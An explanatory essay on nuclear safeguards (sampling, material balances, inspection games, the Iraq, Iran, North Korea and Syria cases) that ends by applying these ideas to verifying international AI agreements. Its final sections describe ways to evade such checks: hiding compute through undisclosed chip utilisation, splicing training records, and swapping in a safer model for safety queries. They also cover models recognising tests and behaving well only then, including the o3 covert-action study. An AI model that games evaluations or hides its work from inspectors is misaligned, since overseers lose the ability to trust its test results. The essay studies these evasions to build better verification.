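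How much this matters is still disputed. Besides the annual balance, the agency uses seals and cameras, checks that the plant matches its declared design, and may keep inspectors continuously at plants that handle a lot of plutonium. Someone who wanted 8 kg would have to get it past all of these, so the overall chance of detection could be far higher than 6%. But the chance that a camera catches a clever insider is much harder to quantify than the chance that a random sample includes a particular can. The defence of inspection at these plants therefore depends mostly on measures whose effect is hard to quantify.

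Another reply is to close the balance more often, using what the agency calls near-real-time accountancy. If the plant in the example did so every month, with the same 1% error, the monthly error would be about 7 kg, and inspectors would have a 95% chance of detecting a sudden loss of 22 kg, down from 263 kg. However, a diverter could still hide a loss of two-thirds of a kilogram each month, which is again about a tenth of a standard deviation, and would have 8 kg by the end of the year. Adding the months together helps if the errors are random, but not if the same calibration error affects all of them.

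Monthly balances also require estimates of the plutonium inside working machinery, since the operator cannot empty the plant that often. The IAEA Bulletin (1990) warned that automation might make material in such plants less accessible for verification. Lyman doubts that operators achieved what they claimed. The operator of Britain's Thorp reprocessing plant called its near-real-time accounting fully operational in 2001, but after a leak in 2005 it said its accounting system was not designed to track material closer to real time.

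A discrepancy can also be obvious and still take years to explain. At a Japanese plant that made plutonium fuel, 69 kg was unaccounted for by 1994. Powder sticking to the equipment was a serious problem, and the instrument for measuring it had an uncertainty of about 15%, which is more than 10 kg on 69 kg. The IAEA therefore could not exclude the loss of a significant quantity. The operator resisted cutting open the equipment until a campaign group made the dispute public. It then spent $100 million on cleaning and replacement, and announced in late 1996 that the unaccounted-for amount was below 10 kg. Accounting had revealed the discrepancy but could not show whether the plutonium was in the machines or somewhere else.

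### When a chance of detection deters

Inspectors would rather prevent violations than catch them. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) studies this with game theory. In an inspection game, an inspector checks whether another party is keeping a legal obligation that it may have an interest in breaking. Ideally, the best inspection scheme makes compliance the better choice for that party. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus and Zamir, 1995) treats such games as an extension of ordinary statistical testing. The material balance is a statistical test, but someone chooses the size of the loss and may know exactly how the test works.

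The developer who weighed a gain G from an undetected violation against a loss L from a detected one was playing a simple game of this kind. For a government in the same position, with d now standing for the detection probability instead of the number of falsified cans, compliance is the better choice when:

*d > G / (G + L)*

If G is 1 and L is 3, the threshold is 25%. For the store of 300 cans, the inspectors can reach it by checking 21. As long as the government knows this, the inspectors could cut their sample from 132 cans to 21 without causing a violation. If they then cut it to 20, the detection probability falls from 25.2% to 24.1% and the government cheats. The chance of a successful diversion jumps from zero to 76%. Inspectors watching only the detection probability would see nothing unusual, because it has been falling by about a percentage point with each can dropped from the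 sample.

Deterrence can also collapse when the inspectors change nothing. Suppose that other governments lose interest in punishing violations, so that L falls from 3 to 0.1. The threshold rises to 91%, and even the full sample of 132 cans is no longer a deterrent. The inspectors' calculations don't include L, so the regime would fail without any change in their reports, even if they measured the detection probability perfectly.

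False alarms weaken deterrence too, because complying is less attractive if inspectors sometimes accuse the innocent. If α is the false-alarm probability and a false accusation costs as much as a true one, a government that complies expects to lose αL. The condition becomes:

*d > (G + αL) / (G + L)*

With 5% false alarms, the threshold in the example rises from 25% to about 29%. The true increase is probably smaller, because a false alarm usually leads to an investigation rather than a punishment. The annual balance at the reprocessing plant has a 6% chance of detecting an 8 kg theft, so it would be far too weak on its own.

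The inspectors must also detect the violation while it still matters. *Timely inspection and deterrence* adds a "critical time" to the game, after which detection comes too late. Suppose this is one month and the inspectors visit once a year on a random date. Even if they never miss anything on a visit, the chance that they come in the month after the violation is one in 12, or about 8%. With three visits on independent random dates it is 23%, and with four it is 29%. A threshold of 25% therefore requires four visits a year, on dates the government can't predict.

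Inspectors often have to divide their effort among several sites. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* shows that they should spread it evenly if each extra unit of effort improves detection less than the one before, and concentrate it on one randomly chosen site if each extra unit improves detection more. When inspectors sample cans, each additional can checked improves detection by less than the last. With two identical stores and enough staff to check 132 cans, checking 66 in each gives a 63% chance of detection at either, while checking all 132 in one store chosen at random gives only 45% on average. If G equals L, deterrence requires a 50% chance of detection, so only the even split deters both operators. *Deterrence, technology, and the sensible distribution of arms control verification resources* (Avenhaus and Canty, 2011) applies game theory to dividing resources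 among states under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

Deterrence is also hard to sustain because success makes inspections look unnecessary. Suppose a visit costs the inspectors 0.1 and always stops a violation, while a missed violation costs them 1. If the government always complied, the inspectors would save money by not visiting, and then the government would cheat. When neither side can see the other's plans, the only stable outcome is for both to act at random. The inspectors visit 25% of the time and the government cheats 10% of the time. At these rates, the government does equally well by cheating or complying, and the inspectors do equally well by visiting or not. If the inspectors can instead publicly commit to visiting 26% of the time, the government does best by always complying. A regime that has to argue for its budget every year may find this commitment hard to make.

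### Which numbers anyone has measured

Some of the numbers in this kind of analysis are design goals. The IAEA chose 8 kg, one month and 90% as targets for planning inspections, not as estimates of how often inspectors succeed. It commonly sets its sample sizes for a detection probability of 20%, 50% or 90%. The 90% level describes how many items inspectors selected and does not mean that they would have caught nine out of ten violators.

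The measurement errors are the input to the calculation based most closely on real measurements. The agency estimates them from differences between operators' figures and its own over many past inspections, and it can give operators samples of known content to test their equipment. But the expected 1% error for reprocessing plants comes from operating experience in the 1970s, and a particular plant's error may be smaller or larger.

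Inspectors calculate the chance of finding an emptied can from assumptions, rather than measuring it or setting it as a goal. They assume that the cans to check are chosen randomly and secretly, that all the cans weigh the same, and that the instrument is reliable. The safety proof for the water tank was likewise a correct deduction about a simplified model. If an assumption is false, the calculation still gives 90%, whatever the true figure is. Inspectors can test some of the assumptions with little effort, for example by having a colleague hide a few dummy cans and seeing whether the team finds them.

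Nobody has measured what share of real diversions inspectors catch. Undetected diversions do not appear in any record, and neither do those that inspections deterred. The values of G and L are guesses about what a government wants and fears. The sampling formula also takes N from the operator's list, and inspectors cannot sample a can that is not on that list.

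## When nuclear inspection failed without warning

In the 1980s Iraq declared the research reactors and their fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, to the IAEA, but left out most of its nuclear weapons programme. Inspectors visited about twice a year and found the fuel where it was supposed to be. Meanwhile, scientists were learning to enrich uranium for a bomb in other buildings on the same site and at undeclared plants elsewhere. The inspectors' findings about the fuel were accurate but contained no sign of the weapons programme.

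### Correct declarations and complete ones

A state's declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves out nothing that belongs there. Inspectors test correctness when they sample cans or close a material balance. To test completeness, they have to search places that nobody has told them about. The sampling formula cannot help with this because it starts from the operator's list.

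Suppose inspectors have a 90% chance of detecting a diversion at a declared site, but only a 5% chance of finding a secret site. If u is the probability that a violator uses a secret site, the overall chance of detection is:

*0.9 × (1 − u) + 0.05 × u*

This comes to about 82% if u is 10%, but only 22% if u is 80%. In the second case, if inspectors worked hard enough to raise the 90% to 99%, the total would rise only to 24%, and violators would have another reason to build somewhere else. The IAEA can calculate a figure like the 90%, but nobody knows u or the real chance of finding a secret site.

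The agency's standard agreement, which dates from the early 1970s, covers all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, whether or not the state has declared it. But before 1991, inspectors kept mostly to agreed points inside declared plants, partly because industrial countries wanted to protect commercial secrets.

### Four programmes that others exposed

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council made it accept inspectors with far wider powers. On 28 June, inspectors acting on intelligence photographed lorries leaving a military site with calutrons, large machines that enrich uranium with magnets, while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq had been working on this method since the early 1980s. It had made only about 1.3 kg of enriched uranium, with an average enrichment well below weapons grade, but it was building plants to make much more.

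Iraq had also planned to make a bomb from its declared fuel. In August 1990 it began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from the reactor fuel at Tuwaitha and have a bomb by April 1991. Inspectors checked the fuel in November 1990 and correctly found that it was all there. Despite having extraordinary powers of access for four years, they learned of the plan only in August 1995, after the head of Iraq's weapons programmes defected.

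In August 2002 an opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, revealed that Iran was building secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. Natanz was to hold about 50,000 centrifuges, the spinning machines most countries now use to enrich uranium. Iran replied that it had not yet been obliged to declare the plant. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of the United* (2026), the original rule required Iran to submit a new facility's design, normally no later than 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive. Under that rule, a large plant could remain undeclared for years. The rule did not excuse Iran's failure to report importing 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium in 1991, or its secret tests of centrifuges with uranium at a workshop in Tehran. Iran later told the agency that its centrifuge programme had begun in 1985,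 17 years before the group's announcement.

Libya gave up a secret weapons programme in December 2003, after talks with American and British officials and the seizure of a ship carrying centrifuge parts. On 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building near Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. The United States said the following April that it had been a nuclear reactor, built with North Korean help. By the time inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency reached the site in June 2008, Syria had cleared the ruins and put up another building. The inspectors still found particles of processed uranium, and in 2011 the agency concluded that the destroyed building, which went up while Syria had a safeguards agreement in force, had very likely been a reactor.

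Routine inspection exposed none of these four programmes, which came to light through war, defectors, an opposition group and foreign intelligence services. Four cases are too few to estimate a detection rate. Even if they were a random sample, detecting none of the four would be compatible at the 95% level with any detection rate up to about 53%.

In all four cases, inspection failed silently, as a proof can. While Iraq was building calutrons, the agency reported that it had found no diversion of declared material. Similarly, the proof about the Wi-Fi handshake was true, but the danger lay in something it did not cover.

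### North Korea's mistake about americium

The best example of inspectors discovering a deception themselves comes from North Korea. In its first declaration, in May 1992, North Korea stated that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams from damaged fuel rods. Inspectors wiped surfaces inside the plant at Yongbyon and sent the samples to laboratories.

Plutonium from a reactor contains some plutonium-241, half of which turns into americium-241 in about 14.3 years. Separating the plutonium chemically removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows how long ago the separation took place. After t years:

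*americium-241 / plutonium-241 = 2^(t/14.3) − 1*

This ratio is about 5% after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three. If North Korea had told the truth, the samples would all have been about the same age. Instead, the samples indicated at least three separations, in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

The agency had caught the lie within months of its first inspection, but it could not tell whether North Korea was hiding grams of plutonium or kilograms. American satellite photographs showed two places where the missing waste might be, and in February 1993 the agency demanded access to them. North Korea refused, and in March it announced it would leave the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. It tested its first bomb in 2006. Detection had worked, but governments could not agree on a response that would make North Korea comply.

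The inspectors had also been lucky that the evidence was at the Yongbyon plant, which North Korea had declared. They were already entitled to visit it, so they could take samples there to check whether North Korea's account was complete. They had no such access to Syria's reactor, which Syria had not declared.

### Missing plutonium at Tokai

Large discrepancies can have innocent causes. Much of the 69 kg of plutonium unaccounted for at the Japanese fuel plant, in Tokai, north-east of Tokyo, proved to be stuck inside the equipment. A reprocessing plant at Tokai had a larger discrepancy. In January 2003 Japanese officials acknowledged that, over 25 years, it had recovered 206 kg less plutonium than they had calculated was in the spent fuel, a shortfall of about 3% of the total and nearly 26 significant quantities. They later reduced the discrepancy to 59 kg, mainly by allowing for radioactive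 decay and for plutonium that had gone into the waste.

Nobody has found evidence that Japan diverted any of this plutonium. The discrepancy at Tokai was a measurement problem, which accounting revealed, though slowly. But the size of a discrepancy did not reliably indicate the danger. Japan's accounts were short by enough plutonium for several bombs, though there was probably no violation. Syria's accounts raised no alarm while it was building a reactor.

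### What the repairs achieved

After Iraq, the IAEA's Board of Governors confirmed that inspectors could look for undeclared material. It also replaced the 180-day rule with a requirement that states submit a plant's design as soon as they decide to build it. In 1997 the Board approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement. States that sign it declare much more, including research, uranium mines and factories that make centrifuge parts, and inspectors can visit many more places, usually at 24 hours' notice. More than 140 states have brought a protocol into force.

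Environmental sampling, the method that exposed North Korea, became routine in the late 1990s. An inspector wipes a cotton cloth over a surface, and a laboratory looks for individual particles of uranium or plutonium. Analysts can measure the enrichment of a uranium oxide particle a thousandth of a millimetre across, which weighs about six trillionths of a gram. These particles are hard to clean up completely.

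The third repair was state-level evaluation, in which analysts ask whether everything the agency knows about a state fits together, rather than judging each plant separately. If a state has an Additional Protocol and the analysts find no sign of undeclared activity, the agency may conclude that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. This conclusion covers the completeness of the state's declaration, but it rests on judgement and has no detection probability attached.

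There is some evidence that the repairs work:

- In August 2003 inspectors took samples at the Tehran workshop where Iran had tested centrifuges. Iran had renovated the building, but the samples contained particles of highly enriched uranium. In October Iran admitted the tests.
- South Korea's Additional Protocol came into force in February 2004. That August it disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched about 200 milligrams of uranium with lasers in 2000. The agency had already asked about its laser research and had not obtained the access it wanted.
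- In March 2003 inspectors with wide powers in Iraq reported no sign that it had revived its nuclear programme. After the American-led invasion, a long search by the occupying forces confirmed that they were right.

Iraq's case supports very intrusive inspection rather than the Additional Protocol, since few countries would accept such inspection powers unless they had lost a war. South Korea's case is better evidence for the protocol, because its requirement to declare more seems to have prompted the disclosure. But the experiments were tiny, and the country was not hiding a weapons programme.

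The protocol faced a harder test in Iran, which applied it from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016 to 2021. In 2009, between these periods, Western governments revealed that their intelligence services had found an underground enrichment plant at Fordow. In September 2018, while Iran was applying the protocol, Israel's prime minister publicly identified a warehouse in Tehran. Inspectors took samples there the next year and found uranium particles that Iran had not explained. In 2020, after months of refusals, Iran agreed to let inspectors into two more suspected sites. According to Crisis Group, which researches conflicts, they used the protocol to enter the first site and took samples. Samples from both sites later showed traces of processed uranium.

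In these cases, outsiders raised the suspicion and the agency's new powers helped to confirm it. The repairs have therefore clearly improved what inspectors can establish once they know where to go, but it is much less clear how far they have improved the chance of finding the right place. Nobody has publicly exposed a weapons programme that a state started while applying the protocol. That is encouraging, but the states most likely to start one are also the least likely to accept the protocol, and a successful secret programme would not be publicly known.

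### Iran and the loss of continuity of knowledge

Since 2021 the agency has been losing track of Iran's nuclear programme, and it has announced each loss. Inspectors rely on what they call continuity of knowledge. After measuring the material in a container, they seal the container and may point a camera at it. The measurement remains valid as long as the seal, the recordings and the operator's reports show that nobody has disturbed the container. If there is a gap in this record, inspectors have to measure again, and they may never find out about anything made and removed during the gap.

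In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the extra monitoring it had accepted under its 2015 nuclear deal with six world powers. Later that year Rafael Grossi, director general of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), told the agency's Board that confidence in maintaining continuity of knowledge "had been declining over time" and had recently dropped significantly further, according to Crisis Group. In June 2022 Iran removed all the monitoring equipment provided for in the deal. As a result, the IAEA lost track of how many centrifuges Iran had and how many it was making. The agency considers this loss permanent, according to its report *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

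Up to this point, the case fits the premise fairly well. Inspection weakened in stages, and the agency gave warnings, although Grossi did not quantify his declining confidence.

The next loss of inspections took less than a week. Inspectors visited Fordow on 10 June 2025 and a pilot enrichment plant at Natanz on 11 June. On 12 June Iran told the agency about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to examine it the next day. On 13 June Israel attacked, and the agency stopped its inspections. The United States bombed three of the sites on 22 June, and by the end of the month the agency had withdrawn all its inspectors.

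When the attacks began, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, or about ten significant quantities. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reports that the agency wrote to Iran on 30 July that the check was overdue. By then, the agency had already missed its one-month detection goal. It also warned that the longer the material went unverified, the greater the risk that the agency could give no assurance about it.

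Iran allowed inspectors into some undamaged facilities that autumn, but in November it ended the agreement that allowed these visits. In February 2026 the agency saw regular vehicle traffic in satellite images of the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium, but the images didn't show what was inside the vehicles. American and Israeli attacks began again on 28 February.

In his report of 13 November 2026, Grossi wrote that the agency "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion", according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The agency could not verify the location or state of the 440.9 kg, or the location of another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium. It also did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm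 Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. The Iranian news site Tabnak, which published a Persian text of the report, pointed out that none of this proves that Iran has diverted anything.

By late 2026, inspectors could visit only three of Iran's 22 declared facilities, all at the Bushehr nuclear power station. They could not enter any of the enrichment plants, so they had lost nearly all the information that governments most wanted. Measuring access by the share of sites they could still visit, 14%, would make this failure look more graceful than it was.

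The IAEA can report that it no longer knows where a particular batch of uranium is if it once measured that batch, but it can give only a general warning about plants it has never heard of. It has given such a warning about Iran, stating that it cannot give credible assurance about undeclared activities there until Iran applies the Additional Protocol.

A warning is useful if somebody can act on it. In June 2026 the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum under which, as part of a final deal, Iran would dilute its enriched uranium under the agency's supervision. Three weeks later, according to Tabnak, President Trump declared the memorandum over. In September the Board referred Iran to the Security Council and asked Iran to provide assurance that its declarations were correct and complete. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed* (Murphy, 2026) reports that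 at the Board's meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany were still pressing Iran to readmit inspectors to the bombed sites. By then the agency had gone seventeen months without continuity of knowledge.

Reporting a problem can also make it harder to fix. In November 2024 Iran responded to a critical Board resolution by announcing that it would quadruple its monthly production of 60% enriched uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*. On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran was breaking its safeguards obligations, and Israel attacked the next day. Iran accuses its enemies of using the inspectors' authority as cover for the strikes, and argues that it cannot resume normal inspections while the United States threatens more strikes. Its critics can answer that it was hiding things long before the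 strikes. A government that expects to be bombed after bad findings has less reason to let inspectors in.

### Testing inspectors with planted violations

None of these cases shows what share of violations inspectors catch. The most direct way to measure that is to plant violations and count how many the inspectors find. American officials have done this at airports, where undercover teams pose as passengers and try to carry fake weapons and explosives past screeners.

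In June 2015 ABC News reported that testers working for the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security had gotten through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. One tester set off an alarm, but the officer who searched him missed the fake explosive taped to his back. The government reassigned the acting head of the Transportation Security Administration, which runs the checkpoints, and ordered more training.

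Screeners had caught three out of 70, or about 4%. If the tests were a fair sample, the true rate was probably between 1% and 12%. Even the top of that range is too low for the checkpoints to have stopped most skilled attackers. The agency's routine figures could not have revealed this, because nobody knew how many guns had got through. The 2,212 firearms that screeners found in carry-on bags in 2014 could have been nearly all the guns passengers carried or only a small share of them.

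In 2017 ABC News reported on another round of tests, with a failure rate of about 70 to 80%. Detection may have improved from about 4% to between 20 and 30%, but this is uncertain because the full results are secret and the two rounds may not have been equally difficult. The testers were professionals who understood the equipment. Screeners presumably do better against travellers who have forgotten about a gun in their bag, and such travellers probably account for most of the firearms they find.

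The detection rate at the checkpoints could always be measured, but passengers and most officials did not know it until someone ran the tests, and it applied only to the kinds of attack the testers tried. Nuclear inspectors can use the same method for parts of their work. The IAEA, for example, sends its laboratories swipes of known composition to check that they find the right particles. Testing whether analysts would notice a secret plant is much harder, because no government will build one as a test. But a government could privately agree with the director general to leave a small, harmless laboratory off its declaration and see whether anyone noticed. A few such tests would provide the first measurement of completeness, though they would be a poor guide to the chance of finding a reactor in the Syrian desert.

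## What AI inspectors could measure

An AI inspectorate could do some of the same calculations as the IAEA. Advanced chips are physical objects made in a few factories, so inspectors could check whether a random sample is where the owners say it is. But inspectors would mainly want to know what the chips had computed and what the resulting model could do, and both are much harder to measure.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider how governments could check rules on projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. One such rule might be that developers must test a powerful model for dangerous abilities before releasing it widely. Inspectors would have to establish four things:

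1. The developer really did the work it declared.
2. That work complied with the rules.
3. The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
4. The developer has no undeclared data centres or large, scattered collections of chips.

A violator has to get past only one of these checks and will choose the weakest, so the overall chance of detection is roughly that of the weakest check. This estimate doesn't hold if the violator splits a forbidden project into pieces, each small enough to escape a different check. To account for this, Baker and colleagues suggest setting a lower limit for each check than for the project as a whole.

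They describe six layers of inspection, each of which could in principle cover all four points: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure signals such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If each layer had a 50% chance of catching a violation and their misses were independent, all six would miss it one time in 64. But a government that can frighten its engineers into silence weakens both the interviews and the whistleblower programme, and can more easily hide tampering with the sensors. Nobody knows each layer's real chance of catching a violation either, because many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested.

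### Counting chips

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose that inspectors start by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that none leave. Governments could begin this immediately if they were willing to let inspectors in. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than look for secret data centres, because the chip supply chain is narrow and a secret data centre may be hard to spot. Baker and colleagues describe a version in which inspectors track random samples of chips from the factory until the owners destroy them.

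The sampling formula for cans of plutonium also works for chips. Suppose a country has a million registered chips, and some of them have gone to a secret project:

| Missing chips | Chance of detection if inspectors check 300 | Chance of detection if inspectors check 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 26% | 95% |
| 100 | 3% | 26% |

To have a 90% chance of catching the theft of four cans out of 300, nuclear inspectors had to check nearly half of them. With AI chips, checking 300 out of a million is enough for the same chance of catching the diversion of 10,000. A big training project needs so many chips that even a tiny sample will probably reveal that some are missing. If the project needs only 100 chips, the same sample is almost useless.

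As in nuclear inspection, the detection probability falls smoothly and anyone can calculate it. The weakness is also the same, because inspectors can only sample chips that are on the register. They could miss chips that someone smuggled or bought before the register began. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023 alone, and they think inspectors could trace many existing chips, but perhaps not all. Each chip would also need an identity that is hard to fake, or an owner could show inspectors the same chip twice. When inspectors miss a diversion, their report lists 300 chips in the right places, just as it would if none had gone missing. No inspectorate has tried this on a whole country's chips, so the percentages are calculations rather than measurements.

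Krawec proposes that developers list other equipment as well as chips, including memory, networking hardware and cooling systems. Inspectors could then compare the entries and question, for example, why a data centre that listed 10,000 chips had enough cooling for 20,000. She gives her highest feasibility rating to a public database of news, patents, shipping records and company announcements, which independent researchers could build without anyone's permission. The IAEA's analysts each spend between five minutes and an hour a day keeping their equivalent database in order. Such a database might help to find unlisted data centres, but nobody knows what share of secret projects would leave a trace in it. Krawec rates how easily someone could introduce each tool, not how many violations it would catch.

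### Checking what the chips did

A chip can sit in its registered place and work on a forbidden project. To rule this out, inspectors could use compute accounting, which resembles the material balance at a plutonium plant. They add up the hours for which the chips were running and see whether the declared work explains them:

*hours explained = verified work / (maximum work per chip-hour × utilisation)*

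Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical maximum that goes into useful work. Baker and colleagues report that it ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the task, the hardware and the skill of the programmers, and that no simple measurement reveals it.

Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, which makes 7.2 million chip-hours. Each chip could do at most 100 units of work an hour, and the inspectors have verified 288 million units of declared work. If they assume 40% utilisation, the declared work explains all 7.2 million hours:

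*288 million / (100 × 0.4) = 7.2 million*

But if the developer's engineers have reached 50% without disclosing it, the declared work took only 5.76 million hours. The other 1.44 million are free for something else, as if the developer had 2,000 secret chips for the whole month. The accounts still balance, so the inspectors see no sign of a violation. They could guard against this by assuming 50%, but then an honest developer that manages only 40% would appear to be hiding a fifth of its computing. Like the inspectors at the plutonium plant, they have to choose between missing violations and making false accusations.

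Baker and colleagues suggest helping honest developers reach the assumed efficiency, and comparing the chips' pattern of power use with the pattern the declared work should produce. Even so, they expect sensors outside the chips to work only for agreements that can tolerate a significant margin of error.

The formula also relies on the inspectors having verified the declared work, which they could do by repeating random parts of it. Developers save snapshots of a model during training, so inspectors can redo the computation from one snapshot and check whether it produces the next. Suppose there are 1,000 stretches between snapshots and the inspectors repeat 50 of them. If the developer has faked 100 stretches, the inspectors have a better than 99% chance of repeating at least one of those. But a developer might join the records of two different training runs and present them as one. Only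 the stretch containing the join would be false, and the inspectors would have a 5% chance of repeating it. They would therefore also run a quick test on every stretch, such as looking for a sudden jump in the model's weights.

An honest developer's results may not match exactly either, because of the same rounding differences that caused problems for the neural-network verifiers. Baker and colleagues think developers can remove these differences when a finished model is answering questions, for example by having it calculate with whole numbers. For training, some experiments suggest that the random differences are small compared with the signs of cheating. But researchers have tested the defences in only a few experiments, and against forms of cheating they had thought of themselves. These tests are useful evidence, but they do not show how often the defences would detect cheating by a government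 that is looking for new methods.

Secrecy is another obstacle. To repeat part of a training run, inspectors need the code, data and weights, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. They would therefore have to work in a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak anything, which Scher and Thiergart call a tall order.

They also propose a blunter method that requires no access to the code. Chips that train a model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, whereas chips that answer questions in text send out very little. Inspectors could let groups of, say, 128 chips communicate freely with each other but limit the connection between each group and the outside. The chips could still serve customers but couldn't efficiently join a large training run. This is much easier to verify because inspectors would check cables rather than calculations, but it is only an option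 for data centres whose owners are willing to give up large-scale training.

### Asking the staff

Big AI projects involve a lot of people, any of whom might talk. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google's paper on Gemini lists 1,254. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would do so is:

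*1 − 0.99²⁸⁷ ≈ 94%*

If the violator needs only 20 people, the chance falls to 18%. It may be even lower, because a violator would choose loyal people and watch them closely. People are also more likely to stay silent when they see their colleagues stay silent. Baker and colleagues also expect AI to take over more of the engineering, which would reduce the number of potential witnesses.

Specialists disagree about how well whistleblower programmes and interviews would work. Scher and Thiergart consider them likely to be effective, while Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear, since it depends on how many accomplices there are and how well they can lie. Neither group can cite a detection rate. The American financial regulator paid whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023, which shows that people do come forward when the rewards are high. But nobody knows how many frauds went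 unreported, and an interview with an employee who reports nothing sounds much the same whether or not there is something to hide.

Baker and colleagues would have many employees visit the inspectors regularly, so that a visit would not identify anyone as an informant. Current practice is far from this. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whoever is right about the dismissals, such fear would lower the 1% in the calculation by an amount that inspectors could not measure.

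### A threshold that will not stay still

Unlike a kilogram of plutonium, a given amount of computing power becomes more dangerous as researchers find better algorithms, because developers then need less of it to produce a model with a given ability. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments should be able to halt training runs above a certain size, but acknowledges that progress in algorithms would soon make any fixed limit outdated.

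Suppose governments ban training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations because that is what it takes to train a model that can help someone make a biological weapon. If the computing required halves every year, after three years a developer can train such a model with an eighth as much and break no rule. The inspectors might still catch 95% of runs over the limit and report this accurately, but they would catch none of the dangerous models below it. As with a proof that uses the wrong specification, nothing in their reports would show the failure.

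One remedy is to keep lowering the threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest doing so whenever a new model reaches a given score on a broad set of tests with less computing than its predecessors needed. They would also let regulators make the change quickly, as the European Commission can under the EU's AI Act. Belfield describes a threshold that rises over time so that the rules affect only the few companies at the frontier. This keeps the burden small but lets the dangerous capabilities of earlier frontier models spread to smaller developers. Lowering the threshold would keep those capabilities under control, but more and more developers would need to be inspected.

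It also makes violations harder to detect. Imagine a country with 100,000 declared chips, where the inspectors' accounts leave 5% of the computing unexplained. A violator could hide the work of 5,000 chips in that margin, which is too few if a dangerous model takes 80,000. But if the requirement halves every year, the project fits inside the margin after four years. If the number of chips in the country also doubles every year, it fits after two, when the requirement and the margin are both 20,000 chips. The reprocessing plant had a similar problem, since its measurement error grew with the amount of plutonium going through it until 8 kg was too small to detect, although the 8 kg threshold stayed fixed while the number of chips needed here shrinks.

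Baker and colleagues conclude that inspectors probably cannot indefinitely prevent everyone from obtaining a particular capability. They see inspection as a way to delay the spread of the newest capabilities so that governments have time to study them and prepare defences.

A stocktake would not reveal that someone had copied a model's weights, because the owner would still have them all. The material balance for plutonium depends on theft leaving the owner with less of it. Weights also take up very little room. A model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each occupies 140 gigabytes, and Baker and colleagues cite a price of $90 for a drive that could hold 14 copies.

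Someone who stole a model's weights would need far fewer chips to run it than it took to train it. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that small-scale use of a frontier model might be dangerous and that power sensors, interviews and whistleblowers would probably miss it. Scher and Thiergart would therefore use strong security to keep the weights inside a closely monitored data centre. This might work if the security is in place before anyone copies the weights, but inspectors have no good way of finding a copy afterwards.

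### Testing the model itself

Since computing power is only a rough guide to danger, inspectors can also test what a model does. They might ask it to help with a simulated cyberattack, or give it a chance to deceive its user and see whether it does. This is a second kind of inspection, and it comes closer to what people are worried about. It can also produce a detection probability. If a dangerous model misbehaves in 5% of tests, and the tests are independent, the chance that it does so at least once in 100 tests is:

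*1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%*

The inspectors must first make sure they are testing the right model. Baker and colleagues mention that a developer could write code that swaps in a safer model whenever a question concerns safety. Even with the right model, the calculation fails if the model behaves well because it can tell it is being tested.

How much this matters depends on whether the misses share a cause. Suppose the model has a 30% chance of recognising each test, independently of the others. It then misbehaves in 3.5% of tests instead of 5%, and 100 tests still have a 97% chance of exposing it. Now suppose instead that there is a 30% chance that the model has learned to recognise every test of this style. It recognises the same number of tests on average, but the inspectors' chance of exposing it is about 70% after 100 tests and still about 70% after 1,000.

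Clean results are therefore much weaker evidence of safety than they look. If one model in ten is dangerous, 100 clean tests cut the chance that the tested model is dangerous to about 0.3% when the tests' misses are independent, but only to about 3% when the misses share a cause. In the second case, another 900 clean tests hardly change the chance.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI ran into this problem in a September 2025 study. They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information, and the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the model also wrote more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test. It took fewer covert actions when the researchers made it more aware of being tested, and more when they made it less aware. They could not rule out that some of the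 improvement came from the model recognising the tests. The rate in ordinary use may therefore be higher than 0.4%, but how much higher cannot be determined from these tests alone.

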